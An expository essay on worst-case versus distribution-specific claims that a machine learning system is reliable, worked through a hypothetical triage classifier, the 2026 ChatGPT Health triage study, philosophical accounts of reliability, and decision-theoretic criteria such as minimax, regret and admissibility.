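# Worst-case and distribution-specific support for claims that a machine learning system is reliable

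## What a claim of reliability says

In machine learning, a developer collects cases with known answers and uses an algorithm to fit a function to them. The function then gives answers for new cases, some of which are wrong. Calling such a system reliable means claiming that it is rarely wrong. People make this claim about spam filters, credit scores and, more recently, chatbots that tell patients whether to go to hospital.

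"Rarely" refers to a frequency, and a frequency depends on which cases one counts. The claim can mean that the system errs rarely under every condition it might meet, or that it errs rarely under the conditions it does meet. Statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald founded between 1939 and 1950, has tools for the first meaning. In everyday machine learning practice, developers score a system on test cases, which mostly addresses the second.

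### A classifier for urgent patients

Suppose a hospital wants a program at the front desk of its walk-in clinic that marks each arriving patient as urgent or not urgent. The hospital has 5,000 old records. Each contains the clerk's desk entry (such as age, main complaint, heart rate and oxygen level) and a verdict that physicians reached later from the whole file. The desk entry is the input, x, and the physicians' verdict counts as the correct answer, y. The program is a classifier, a function f that takes x and returns "urgent" or "not urgent".

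A *distribution*, P, gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer in some population. For the clinic, P specifies the share of patients who are urgent (say 5%), the share who arrive with chest pain, and how often chest pain at a given age and heart rate is serious. The emergency department across the road has a different P, and the clinic's own P may be different in January.

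*Loss* measures how bad one output is, given the correct answer. The simplest scheme assigns 1 to an error and 0 otherwise. This counts a missed heart attack the same as a needless alarm, so a hospital might prefer to assign 10 to the first and 1 to the second. Such choices affect published figures. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) from 2% (9 of 581) to 17.2% (151 of 877). The reviewers suggest that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition, which counted only potentially harmful under-triage.

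*Risk* is expected loss under a given distribution:

R(f, P) = the average of L(f(x), y) over cases (x, y) from P,

where L is the loss. With the 0/1 scheme, which applies from here on unless the text names another, risk is simply the error rate. An average can hide a good deal. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, list rare catastrophes and poor results for small groups among the things that a low average loss does not rule out, and they survey other summaries that could take its place. The average remains the standard one.

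The hospital doesn't know P and has only a sample. The usual theory assumes *independent sampling*, which means that every record comes from the same P and no record affects the chances of what the next one contains. If forty of the records come from a single bus crash, the assumption fails, and the 5,000 records carry less information than 5,000 independent ones would.

The hospital splits its records at random, giving 4,000 to the algorithm as a *training set* and withholding 1,000 as a *held-out test set*. It withholds them because a flexible enough function can fit its training cases almost perfectly without learning anything useful. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey by the philosophers Grote, Genin and Sullivan, gives the extreme case of a deep neural network that fits pure noise very well and then fails on the next batch. The survey explains that f's success rate on cases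 that played no part in choosing it is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases from the same distribution. The estimate is not systematically too high, but it can still mislead if the test set happens to be unrepresentative. Suppose f makes 34 mistakes on the 1,000 held-out patients. For now, we will treat 3.4% as its exact error rate at the clinic.

The word "model" can refer to a trained model or to the procedure that produced it. The function f is a *trained model*. It is fixed, so the same desk entry always gets the same answer. The *training procedure* is the method that produced f from these 4,000 records, and it would have produced a different function from another 4,000. Suppose the hospital reruns the procedure on two fresh samples from the same population and gets models with error rates of 2.9% and 6.3%. The average over the three runs is 4.2%. A clinic about to install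 f should care about f's own error rate of 3.4%, because it won't use the other two models. A vendor who plans to retrain at fifty hospitals should care about the average, and probably about the 6.3% as well. In symbols, if A is the procedure and D a training sample, the trained model is A(D), and the procedure's risk is the average of R(A(D), P) over all the samples D that could have been drawn.

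### Two readings of "f is reliable"

Risk takes two arguments, f and P. The sentence "f is reliable" supplies only the first, so it is incomplete until somebody adds the second. There are two ways to do it:

- R(f, P) is small for every P in a set S.
- R(f, P\*) is small, where P\* is the distribution that the system faces in use.

The first claim is worst-case and the second is distribution-specific. S is the set of distributions that the person making the claim treats as possible, which decision theorists call the *state space*.

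A model can pass the second reading and fail the first. Suppose that f misses 30% of urgent patients and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and that these two rates hold wherever the hospital installs it. If a share q of the patients are urgent, then

R(f, P) = 0.30q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.28q.

| Where f is in use | Urgent share q | Missed, per 1,000 patients | False alarms, per 1,000 | Error rate |
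|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-in clinic | 5% | 15 | 19 | 3.4% |
| Emergency department | 50% | 150 | 10 | 16.0% |
| Ambulance arrivals | 90% | 270 | 2 | 27.2% |

Let "small" mean at most 5%. If P\* is the clinic's distribution, f is reliable on the second reading. If S contains all three rows, the same f is unreliable on the first reading, by a wide margin. By the formula, the worst-case claim would be true only if the urgent share q stayed at or below about 10.7% across S. The example is also mild, because only the urgent share changes. Ambulance patients differ from walk-in patients in other ways too, so in practice the 30% and 2% error rates would also change.

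The worst-case claim implies the distribution-specific one whenever P\* belongs to S. If the hospital defined S too narrowly and P\* lies outside it, a proof about every member of S does not bound the risk at the clinic.

The argument for the second reading is that errors only happen to patients who turn up. Low risk in a population that the clinic never sees doesn't help it, and achieving that low risk can mean more errors on the patients it does see. A more cautious classifier that misses only 5% of urgent patients but flags 15% of the rest would never exceed a 15% error rate at any urgent share, half of f's worst figure. At the clinic, though, it would err on 14.5% of patients, against 3.4% for f. (A loss that gave enough weight to missed patients could reverse the comparison.) The argument for the first reading is that P\* describes future patients, and the hospital only has records of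 past ones. The emergency department across the road may close and send its patients over, which would change the mix. Researchers call this kind of difference between test data and deployment *distribution shift*, and a claim about a set S still holds after the shift if S already includes the new mix. The choice between the readings therefore depends on how well the hospital knows P\* and how serious the consequences of being wrong about it would be.

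### Where the two readings come from

Wald's first paper on the subject, published in 1939, set out one mathematical structure general enough for both estimation and hypothesis testing, with a "weight function" (today's loss) and a risk function, according to a biography at the University of St Andrews. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the mature version, in which a decision maker sees some data and must act, knowing only that the truth lies somewhere in the state space. Wald interpreted this as a two-player zero-sum game, and one of his solutions, the minimax rule, minimizes the highest risk over the state space. Holland and Tanabe note that Wald's "loss" corresponds roughly to what machine learning now calls the risk of a trained model, and that his "risk" averages that quantity over training samples, which makes it a property of the procedure.

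Learning theory started from a narrower question. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early learning machine. A 1962 proof showed that its algorithm reaches zero training errors whenever a flat boundary can separate the two classes, but left open how it would do on new cases. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis addressed the underlying question by bounding the gap between observed error frequencies and true error probabilities for a whole class of functions at once. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* states the general problem as minimising the risk when the distribution P is unknown, which is done by minimising the average loss on the training set instead. Bounds of this type hold whatever P may be, but they relate the errors on a sample from P to the risk under that same P. They don't support the worst-case reading, because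 a sample from the clinic gives no bound for the emergency department.

Researchers later came to judge models by their accuracy on test sets. In an influential 2001 article, the statistician Leo Breiman called this accuracy "the criterion for how good the model is", and wrote that the theory assumed only that the data were sampled independently from an unknown distribution. The statistician David Cox replied in the same journal that he was willing to prefer Breiman's black-box methods for predictions under conditions close to those of the data. He wrote that under quite different conditions, prediction without an understanding of the underlying process becomes "more and more tentative", and Breiman agreed.

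Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, retell that exchange and want to reopen it. They argue that Wald's framework should replace the usual test-set practice, because a held-out score concerns one training sample and one population, while Wald's approach evaluates a method across all the samples and populations that the state space allows. They concede that the computation is often hard and has to proceed case by case. The reliance on a single training sample matters a great deal to the vendor but little to the hospital, which will install only f. Both should worry that the score concerns a single population.

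### A dispute from 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. More than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested the product's triage recommendations. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes the test, which used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and produced 960 answers. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies, the system recommended something less urgent than going to the emergency department at once, and this 51.6% rate was the figure that made the news.

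Those 64 answers come from two scenarios. The system under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The paper's supplement also reports 128 answers on four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the system under-triaged none of them. If all six scenarios are weighted equally, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. If every case were asthma, it would be 88%, and if every case were stroke, it would be zero. Each of these rates estimates R(f, P) for some distribution P, with a loss that counts only missed emergencies, but none of those distributions is the mix of emergencies that users bring to the product.

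An OpenAI spokesperson raised this objection, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers had already argued that a system that fails on clean clinical descriptions is unlikely to do better on the incomplete ones that consumers type. That is plausible, but real users can also answer follow-up questions, which the system was not allowed to ask in the test.

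In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter by giving the study's four emergency cases (the two scenarios, each with and without measurements such as lab values) to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original exam-like format, 50% when the same cases arrived in a patient's own words and the models replied in prose, and 21% when they had to answer those same messages with a single letter. Rewording the message changes P, and mapping a paragraph of advice onto a four-step scale affects the loss. The experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that nobody should read the headline rate as an estimate of how the product behaves in use.

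The asthma result still counts against the worst-case claim that ChatGPT Health rarely misses emergencies in any plausible population. Anyone making that claim has to explain the 28 misses in 32 or dispute the physicians' label, as a clinician working with Fraile Navarro did. The result is weak evidence against the claim that ChatGPT Health rarely misses emergencies among its actual users, because the test did not sample those users. But OpenAI's objection does not support that claim, because the statement that Healthcare Brew printed gives no error rate for real conversations.

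## Deciding which conditions the claim must cover

f can meet the 5% limit on a narrow set S and miss it on a wider one, as it did with the clinic and the emergency department. If the claim is about P\* alone, S has one member. If S contains every distribution, f's highest risk is 100%, because one of those distributions contains only patients whom f gets wrong. The hospital must therefore choose S before it can apply any criterion. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what should guide that choice.

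### Conditions that the hospital cannot rule out

Dominitz and Manski want a broad S that covers the possible training samples, the populations that might supply them, and every population in which somebody may use the predictions. The hospital already has f, so its S needs to cover only the populations in which f might be used.

That leaves open what "might" means. Lin (2024), in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, ties it to the inquirer's background assumptions. A possible world belongs in the state space if it is compatible with them. In Lin's example, a scientist wants to test whether at least half of the marbles in an urn are red. If she assumes that the urn holds exactly 100 marbles, there are 101 possible worlds, one for each possible number of red marbles. If she assumes only that it holds between 10 and 100, other proportions become possible, such as one third,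 and the state space grows. A test has a significance level of 5% if, in every world in the state space where the hypothesis is true, the test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it. The scientist can work this out from her assumptions, without finding out what is in the urn.

Lin calls this view internalist reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a method justifies beliefs by being reliable. Internalists hold that people can, in principle, assess their own justification by reflecting on what they assume and what follows from it. The two views seem to conflict because people cannot learn by reflection how often a method errs in the actual world. Lin removes the conflict by requiring the method to be reliable in every world that the assumptions allow, whether or not the actual world is one of them.

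*Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning* (Lin, 2024), a reply to the philosopher Jun Otsuka's book *Thinking about Statistics*, describes Otsuka's reading of the same statistics as, by contrast, externalist. On this reading, whether a test is justified depends on its actual chance of error, whatever the scientist has reason to believe. Lin objects that in a standard textbook the state space never consists of the actual world alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a statistician who knew which world was actual would have nothing left to infer, so a textbook could hardly use such an example. Lin also describes an externalist reading that avoids the objection, on which the state space contains the worlds compatible with what the inquirer *knows*. These always include the actual world, because nobody can know something false.

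The two readings lead to different conclusions about the clinic when an assumption fails. Suppose the urgent share has stayed between 3% and 7% for years, and the hospital assumes that it will not exceed 10%. Under this assumption, the highest risk is 0.02 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 4.8%. Then the emergency department across the road closes, the urgent share rises to 30%, and f errs on 10.4% of patients. The hospital had a justification for using f by Lin's standard, but it doesn't have one now by Otsuka's, because f in fact errs too often.

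Lin accepts that both kinds of justification have a role, and the example supports this. An inquiry into the hospital's conduct would ask whether the 10% assumption was reasonable, while a patient with chest pain needs f to be right. But the hospital can pursue a low actual error rate only through its assumptions, so it matters how well it can support them. A hospital that assumed a maximum of 1% without evidence could do an equally valid calculation. Lin leaves the question of what justifies background assumptions to future work.

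### Performance away from the truth

Spanos (2012), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, objects to judging a method across a set of conditions. He argues that scientists analyse data to learn the true value of an unknown quantity θ, meaning the value θ\* that produced the data. Wald's criteria instead judge a method by its behaviour "for all values" of θ, so values that did not produce the data can affect how the method is rated. Spanos adds that one of these criteria, admissibility, cannot even exclude an estimator that always returns the same number.

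Spanos would therefore define an estimator's error at θ\* only. Mean squared error, for example, becomes the average of (estimate − θ\*)². He argues that this doesn't require knowing θ\*. Suppose we take n independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ\* and variance 1. Their average has a mean squared error of 1/n, and the interval extending 1.96/√n on either side of it covers θ\*, "whatever that happens to be", with 95% probability.

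The reply works in this example because the error is 1/n at every value of θ. The phrase "whatever that happens to be" covers all values, and Spanos derives his result for the true value from that. The method fails when risk varies, as it does for f. To evaluate 0.02 + 0.28q at the true urgent share, the hospital has to know q or at least have limits for it, and those limits define a set S. So even someone who cares only about the true distribution has to argue from a set of candidates.

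Spanos is right, though, that the hospital should not let remote candidates decide the matter. Recall the more cautious classifier, which misses 5% of urgent patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. Its risk is 0.15 − 0.10q, and the two classifiers do equally well when

0.02 + 0.28q = 0.15 − 0.10q, which gives q ≈ 34%.

Below that share f is better, and above it the cautious classifier is. If the hospital can establish that fewer than 34% of its patients will be urgent, then f has the lower risk at every value in S, including the true one. Judging "for all values" and judging at the true value then lead to the same choice. They can conflict only if S extends past the crossing point, and then the hospital doesn't know which classifier is better for its patients. It can avoid this if it has evidence that keeps S on one side of that point.

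Spanos grants, however, that Wald's approach suits acceptance sampling, in which a manufacturer inspects part of a batch to decide whether to ship it, because the errors there have real and roughly known costs. A hospital deciding whether to install f is in much the same position. It wants to miss few heart attacks without raising too many false alarms, and learning the exact value of q is only a means to that end.

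### Cases close to the actual one

Some philosophers look for a set of conditions broader than the actual distribution but narrower than everything possible. Stefan Buijsman would measure reliability over circumstances similar to the actual ones. On his view, an AI system could still justify its users' beliefs even if it does badly on inputs unlike any they have.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, takes a stricter requirement from the theory of knowledge. A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all nearby possible situations where the person would still hold it. Vandenburgh's main example is a system that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The developers took the Covid-positive and Covid-negative images from different collections, and the system learned to use irrelevant differences between them, such as how much space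 appears above the patient's shoulders. It scored excellently on test images from the same collections. But a healthy patient who happened to stand the wrong way could easily have received a Covid diagnosis, so even the correct diagnoses were unsafe.

Safety applies to each output separately, which can change the assessment a good deal. These are f's outputs per 1,000 patients:

| Where f is in use | Marked urgent | Of these, wrong | Marked not urgent | Of these, wrong |
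|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-in clinic | 54 | 19 (35%) | 946 | 15 (1.6%) |
| Emergency department | 360 | 10 (2.8%) | 640 | 150 (23%) |

At the clinic, more than a third of f's "urgent" marks are false alarms, even though its overall error rate is only 3.4%. In the emergency department, "urgent" marks are nearly always right, and the nurses should distrust the "not urgent" ones instead. Vandenburgh makes the same point with a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. This hardly matters where SARS is very rare, but where it is common, none of the detector's Covid diagnoses is safe, not even the correct ones, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS.

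This requirement demands a lot of individual outputs but covers a fairly modest range of conditions. Vandenburgh asks for robustness only to the shifts that one expects in deployment. Deliberate tampering with images is therefore relevant only if the system works somewhere that an attack is likely. Similarly, visitors to a zoo know that they are seeing a zebra when they see one, even though a mule painted to look like one could fool them.

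It is hard to say which cases are near. Distance between computer files is a poor guide. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel changes, though the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, two very different situations have identical pixels. Vandenburgh suggests counting a case as near when its probability, given the system's output, exceeds some threshold. This fits the SARS example well, but it makes nearness depend on the mix of patients in deployment, which the hospital was already unsure of.

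### Correctness on every input

For some tasks, a group at Google DeepMind rejects any restriction to likely or nearby cases. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that general intelligence requires sound deduction, and that sound deduction requires correct answers to all well-formed questions. The developer of a general-purpose system does not know what people will ask it, so no particular distribution of questions can serve as the standard. Their criterion, which they call exact learning, is to minimise

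L\*(f) = the highest value, over all inputs x, of the average loss on cases with input x.

György and colleagues note that L\* equals the highest risk over all input distributions if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed. With 0/1 loss and one correct answer per input, L\* is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for any other.

They prove that a system with a low average error can still be very far from exact. Suppose two rules compare a pair of 20-digit binary numbers. One answers "yes" only if the left number is larger, and the other also answers "yes" if the numbers are equal. On pairs drawn uniformly at random, the rules disagree about once in a million cases, so a training procedure that picks the wrong one has an error rate of about 0.0001%, which almost any user would accept. Yet with fewer than about 524,000 random examples, every training procedure has at least a one-in-four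 chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules. This threshold doubles with each extra digit. Far fewer examples may be enough if they are carefully chosen, or if the system is taught the steps of a method instead of only the answers. In the group's experiment with small logic puzzles, a model trained on written-out reasoning solved every test puzzle of the kind it had trained on and 99.9% of another kind, which still failed their criterion.

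An obvious alternative to the proposal is to keep training larger models on more data until mistakes become too rare to matter. György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models often fix the failures reported in earlier papers. Their own list of failures, which includes slips in elementary word problems, comes from systems that later ones have surpassed. They answer that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. That is a reason to care about rare errors, but it doesn't follow that the learned part of a system must be free of them. In formal mathematics, as the group points out, a program can check each proposed proof, so a mistake by the learned part wastes time but never produces a wrong result.

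Triage has no such checker, and it also falls outside the argument of György and colleagues, who exclude tasks where only data can define the right answer, such as recognising images or speech. The clinic's physicians see the whole file, so they can reach different verdicts on two patients with the same desk entry. If 60% of the patients with some entry are urgent, any classifier that sees only the entry errs on at least 40% of them, so L\* for those patients is at least 40%. Requiring correctness on every input would rule out every classifier that the hospital could build.

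Even for deduction, somebody has to decide which inputs count. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no system can solve every problem, since some are provably beyond all algorithms. If the class of problems is restricted until success is possible, Majumdar writes, "the restriction itself carries all the substantive content". György and colleagues make this restriction with the term "well-formed". Their criterion removes the need to specify how often each question comes up, but somebody must still specify which questions count.

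### Doing without a true distribution

All these positions assume that there is a true distribution, known or unknown. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drops this assumption. It defines reliability relative to a class of hypotheses, an opponent called the Sceptic, and the data that actually occur. A reliable forecaster's prices must not contradict one another, and the Sceptic must not be able to exploit them.

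Prices must not allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that a forecaster considers fair individually but that together lose money in every outcome. Suppose a model gives a patient a 5% chance of being urgent before it sees the heart rate, but the average of the forecasts it would give after seeing it is 10%. An opponent can bet on both and be certain to profit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that a gap of D between the two predictions allows a sure loss of up to D/(1 + D) of the initial wealth, here about 4.8%. The paper notes that this result concerns internal consistency and does not imply that either prediction is inaccurate. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about every patient.

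*Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability* (2010) describes a game in which a player called Sceptic tests forecasts by betting on outcomes. In each round, Forecaster announces probabilities, Sceptic buys a bet at the prices they imply, and Reality produces the outcome. Sceptic may never go into debt. If Sceptic becomes rich anyway, that discredits the forecasts.

Suppose Forecaster gives every patient at the clinic a 5% chance of being urgent, and 5% of patients are. A Sceptic who sees only these forecasts cannot profit systematically. Now suppose Sceptic can also see oxygen levels, and 20 of the next 50 patients with low oxygen turn out to be urgent. If Sceptic bets 1% of current capital on "urgent" for each of these 50, at odds that return twenty times the stake, Sceptic finishes with about 24 times the starting sum. If the 5% forecasts had been right for these patients,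 the chance of ever reaching that multiple would have been at most 1 in 24. The forecasts are therefore unreliable against a Sceptic who sees oxygen levels, even though they are reliable against one who doesn't.

This approach makes the dispute over remote possibilities matter less. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) counts it as an advantage that results in this framework do not depend on the vast regions of possibility that Reality never approaches, which is close to what Spanos wants. The hospital must still decide what the Sceptic sees and which bets to allow, much as it had to decide what goes into S. The game also tests the forecasts only on patients who have already arrived. To claim that f will stay reliable next winter, the hospital needs some assumption about next winter's patients, and with it a set of possible conditions.

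### The highest achievable standard

After choosing S, the hospital has to decide how much to demand across it. Lin (2025), in *A Plea for History and Philosophy of Statistics and Machine Learning*, finds a principle for this in the work of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In 1933 they looked for the best possible test of a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads is at most one half, some test with a 5% significance level detects every violation at least as well as any other test at that level. If the hypothesis is that the chance is exactly one half, no such test exists, because a test that is best at detecting too many heads is poor at detecting too many tails. In 1936 Neyman and Pearson lowered the standard for the second problem only, by excluding tests that are very bad at detecting some violations and looking for the best of the rest.

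Lin calls the general principle achievabilism. According to the weak form, the right standard for a method depends on what is achievable in the problem at hand. According to the strong form, a method is justified only if it meets the highest standard achievable in that problem. Lin makes the strong form conditional because it assumes a ranking of standards with a single highest achievable standard, which may not exist.

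The choice of S determines what is achievable. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate its patients' average heart rate to within one beat per minute, with 95% probability, and that heart rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The sample average needs (1.96σ)² patients, which is 865 if σ is 15 and 38,416 if σ is 100. If σ could be anything, no sample size is enough for every member of S. The hospital then can't have *uniform consistency*, which requires one sample size that works across the whole state space. It can only have *pointwise consistency*, in which the estimate eventually becomes accurate but nobody can say in advance how many patients that will take. But a physician would say that a σ above 50 is absurd for heart rates. With that assumption, 9,604 patients are enough in every remaining case, so uniform consistency is achievable again.

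According to Lin, learning theorists have done the same for classification. Uniform consistency is achievable with almost no assumptions about the distribution when the list of candidate classifiers is small in a certain technical sense. If the list is too large for this, the theorists turn to weaker standards. Lin presents this as an unstated principle that people follow. The principle may describe the theory better than the practice, because Lin also reports computer scientist Moritz Hardt's view that learning theory has had little to do with the progress of deep learning.

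Achievabilism does not settle what the hospital should put in S, though that decision is easily confused with the choice of standard. Suppose the neighbouring emergency department may close, so that S has to include urgent shares up to 50%. Neither classifier keeps its risk within 5% across that set. The hospital could restore the 5% claim by leaving the closure out of S, but it would then be assuming without evidence that the department will stay open. Under achievabilism, the hospital can instead lower the standard, for example by asking only for the available classifier with the lowest worst-case risk across S. That favours the cautious classifier, at 15% against 16% for f. Since 15% is still three times the hospital's limit, the hospital may reasonably install neither.

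## Comparing rules by worst-case risk, regret and admissibility

The hospital chose between f and the cautious classifier by comparing their highest error rates across S. Decision theorists have proposed other ways to choose using error rates, and these can lead to different choices. These methods apply to any *rule*, meaning any fixed way of getting from data to an action, an estimate or a prediction. Trained classifiers, training procedures, formulas for estimating a percentage and coin tosses are all rules. If a rule starts from a random sample, its risk R(r, P) also averages over the samples that could be drawn from P.

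### Two models and a coin toss

Suppose two vendors each offer the hospital a new classifier. The hospital has narrowed S to two populations, its present patients (population 1) and the mix it would see if the emergency department closed (population 2). The table gives the error rate of each model and of a coin toss in both populations. It also gives the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in each population if its designer knew the distribution.

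| Rule | Error rate, population 1 | Error rate, population 2 | Highest error rate | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 5% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 5% | 20% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model B | 16% | 18% | 18% | 11 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45 points |

A rule r *dominates* a rule r′ if

R(r, P) ≤ R(r′, P) for every P in S, and R(r, P) < R(r′, P) for at least one P in S.

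Both models dominate the coin toss. A rule is *admissible* if no available rule dominates it. This is a weak requirement, but it is safe to impose because replacing a rule with one that dominates it cannot raise the risk, whichever population is the real one. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes respect for dominance as close to universally accepted, and adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among admissible rules. A and B are both admissible, since A is better in population 1 and B is better in population 2.

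A *minimax* rule has the lowest possible value of

max R(r, P) over all P in S.

This criterion favours B, whose error rate will be at most 18% whichever population arrives, against 20% for A. But only each model's worst population counts, so A's 11-point advantage among present patients makes no difference. B would still be preferred if A made no errors among them. Dominitz and Manski recount that the statistician Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in a 1951 review of Wald's book and suggested a different one.

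Savage's alternative uses *regret*, the part of a rule's risk that somebody who knew P could have avoided:

regret(r, P) = R(r, P) − the lowest achievable risk under P.

A *minimax-regret* rule minimizes the highest regret over S. A's regret is 0 points in population 1 and 10 in population 2, while B's is 11 and 8. The hospital would pick A because its highest regret is 10 points and B's is 11. This criterion limits how far the chosen rule can fall short of the best achievable result in any population, even one where the best result is poor.

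The regret comparison depends on the benchmark. The hospital would have to estimate the 10% in the first row, and estimates change. If a new algorithm achieved 8% in population 2, A's highest regret would rise to 12 points and B's would stay at 11. The hospital would then switch to B, although neither model had changed.

The hospital can also randomise, for example by sending each patient to model A with probability 3/13, about 23%, and to model B otherwise. The error rate is then 13.5% in population 1 and 18.5% in population 2, so regret is about 8.5 points in both, lower than either model's highest regret. Randomising doesn't reduce the highest error rate, because any use of A raises the error rate in population 2 above B's 18%.

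### Averaging over the populations

Neither minimax criterion uses any estimate of how likely the emergency department is to close. If the hospital has one, it can give each population a weight π(P), with the weights adding up to 1, and compute

average risk of r = the sum of π(P) × R(r, P) over all P in S.

Statisticians call these weights a *prior*. A rule with the lowest average risk under them is a *Bayes rule*, and its average risk is the *Bayes risk*. This criterion gives the best average performance if the weights are sensible. The hospital would rank the rules the same way if it averaged regret instead of risk, because regret subtracts the same amount from every rule's average.

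If population 1 has weight w, A's average error rate is 5w + 20(1 − w) percent and B's is 16w + 18(1 − w) percent. A has the lower average whenever w exceeds 2/13, or about 15%. So B, the minimax choice, is better on average only for someone who thinks the clinic's patients have less than about a 15% chance of staying as they are.

This way of finding the weights behind a choice works for admissible rules in general. In finite problems where randomising is allowed, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some set of weights that are all positive. This is a version of Wald's complete class theorem, presented in the University of Bath's lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory*. The "if" part is easy to prove. When every population has positive weight, a rule that dominated a Bayes rule would have a lower average risk, but a Bayes rule has the lowest average risk by definition.

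To see the other half, we can plot each rule as a point, with its error rate in population 1 on the horizontal axis and its error rate in population 2 on the vertical axis. Randomising between two rules gives every point on the straight line between them, so the full set of points has no dents. The admissible rules form the lower-left edge of this set. Because the edge has no dents, we can draw a straight line that touches it at any chosen point without cutting into the set, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

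Suppose a third model, C, errs on 12% of patients in population 1 and 19% in population 2. Neither A nor B dominates C, but randomising between them can. If the hospital sends 4 in 11 patients to A at random and the rest to B, the error rates are 12% and 18.7%. So no weights on the two populations make C the best choice.

The Bath notes warn against assuming that an admissible rule is always better than an inadmissible one. A is admissible and C is not, but C makes fewer errors in population 2, so A's admissibility alone doesn't mean that a hospital using C should switch to A. The hospital can safely switch only to a rule that dominates C. Statisticians sometimes keep using a rule they know to be inadmissible because nobody has identified one that dominates it.

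If S is infinite, the link between admissible rules and Bayes rules can break. Suppose the hospital estimates one quantity by averaging n measurements with normally distributed errors, and the loss is the squared distance from the true value. The average is admissible, but it isn't a Bayes rule for any ordinary prior. With a normal prior centred on some guess, for example, the Bayes rule always gives a value between the guess and the average. Spreading the prior more widely brings that value closer to the average but never makes them equal. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the link by allowing infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The admissible rules are then exactly those that are Bayes rules for some prior that gives every distribution at least an infinitesimal weight.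 It can still be hard to prove that a particular rule is admissible.

### When the obvious method is inadmissible

Averages also provide the best-known case of a natural rule that fails the test. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate ten unrelated quantities and has one measurement of each, with normal errors of variance 1. If it reports the measurements as they are, the total squared error averages 10, whatever the true values. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein found that, with three or more quantities, another rule always does better. For ten, the hospital can multiply every measurement by

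1 − 8/(the sum of the ten squared measurements).

The average total error is then below 10 for every possible set of true values, and only 2 if they are all zero. Although the total improves, the adjusted estimate may be worse for any one of the ten quantities.

This matters for machine learning because reporting the average is a simple case of *empirical risk minimisation*, the standard method of choosing whatever has the lowest average loss on the sample. Basu, Nguyen and Sun (2019) show in *Admissibility of solution estimators for stochastic optimization* that the method is admissible when the loss from an option is a linear function of the uncertain quantities, however many there are. An example is a courier choosing a route when the travel time on each road is uncertain. The result assumes that the data are normally distributed with an unknown mean and that the set of options is closed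 and bounded.

Their second result concerns Stein's problem with upper and lower limits on each estimate. With these limits, empirical risk minimisation is admissible for up to four quantities, even though it is inadmissible for three or four without them. Basu and colleagues suspect that it is also admissible for five or more, but could not prove this. Neither result covers neural network training, so a developer who fits a network by minimising training loss can't cite these theorems to show that no other procedure dominates that method.

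### A minimax rule for estimating a percentage

The minimax criterion can produce a rule that makes real use of the data and still suits the clinic badly. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the urgent share q from n randomly chosen records, X of which are urgent. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and q. Most people would report X/n. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the minimax rule is instead

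(X + √n/2)/(n + √n).

For n = 100 this is (X + 5)/110, which is the answer the hospital would get by adding ten imaginary patients to the sample, five of them urgent. The expected squared error is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias:

[n·q(1 − q) + n(½ − q)²]/(n + √n)² = 1/(4(1 + √n)²).

The terms in q cancel, so the risk is the same for every urgent share. The rule is also the Bayes rule for a certain bell-shaped prior centred on 50%, so no other rule has a lower average risk under that prior. It is therefore minimax, because any rule with a lower maximum risk would have a lower risk at every q, and hence a lower average under the prior.

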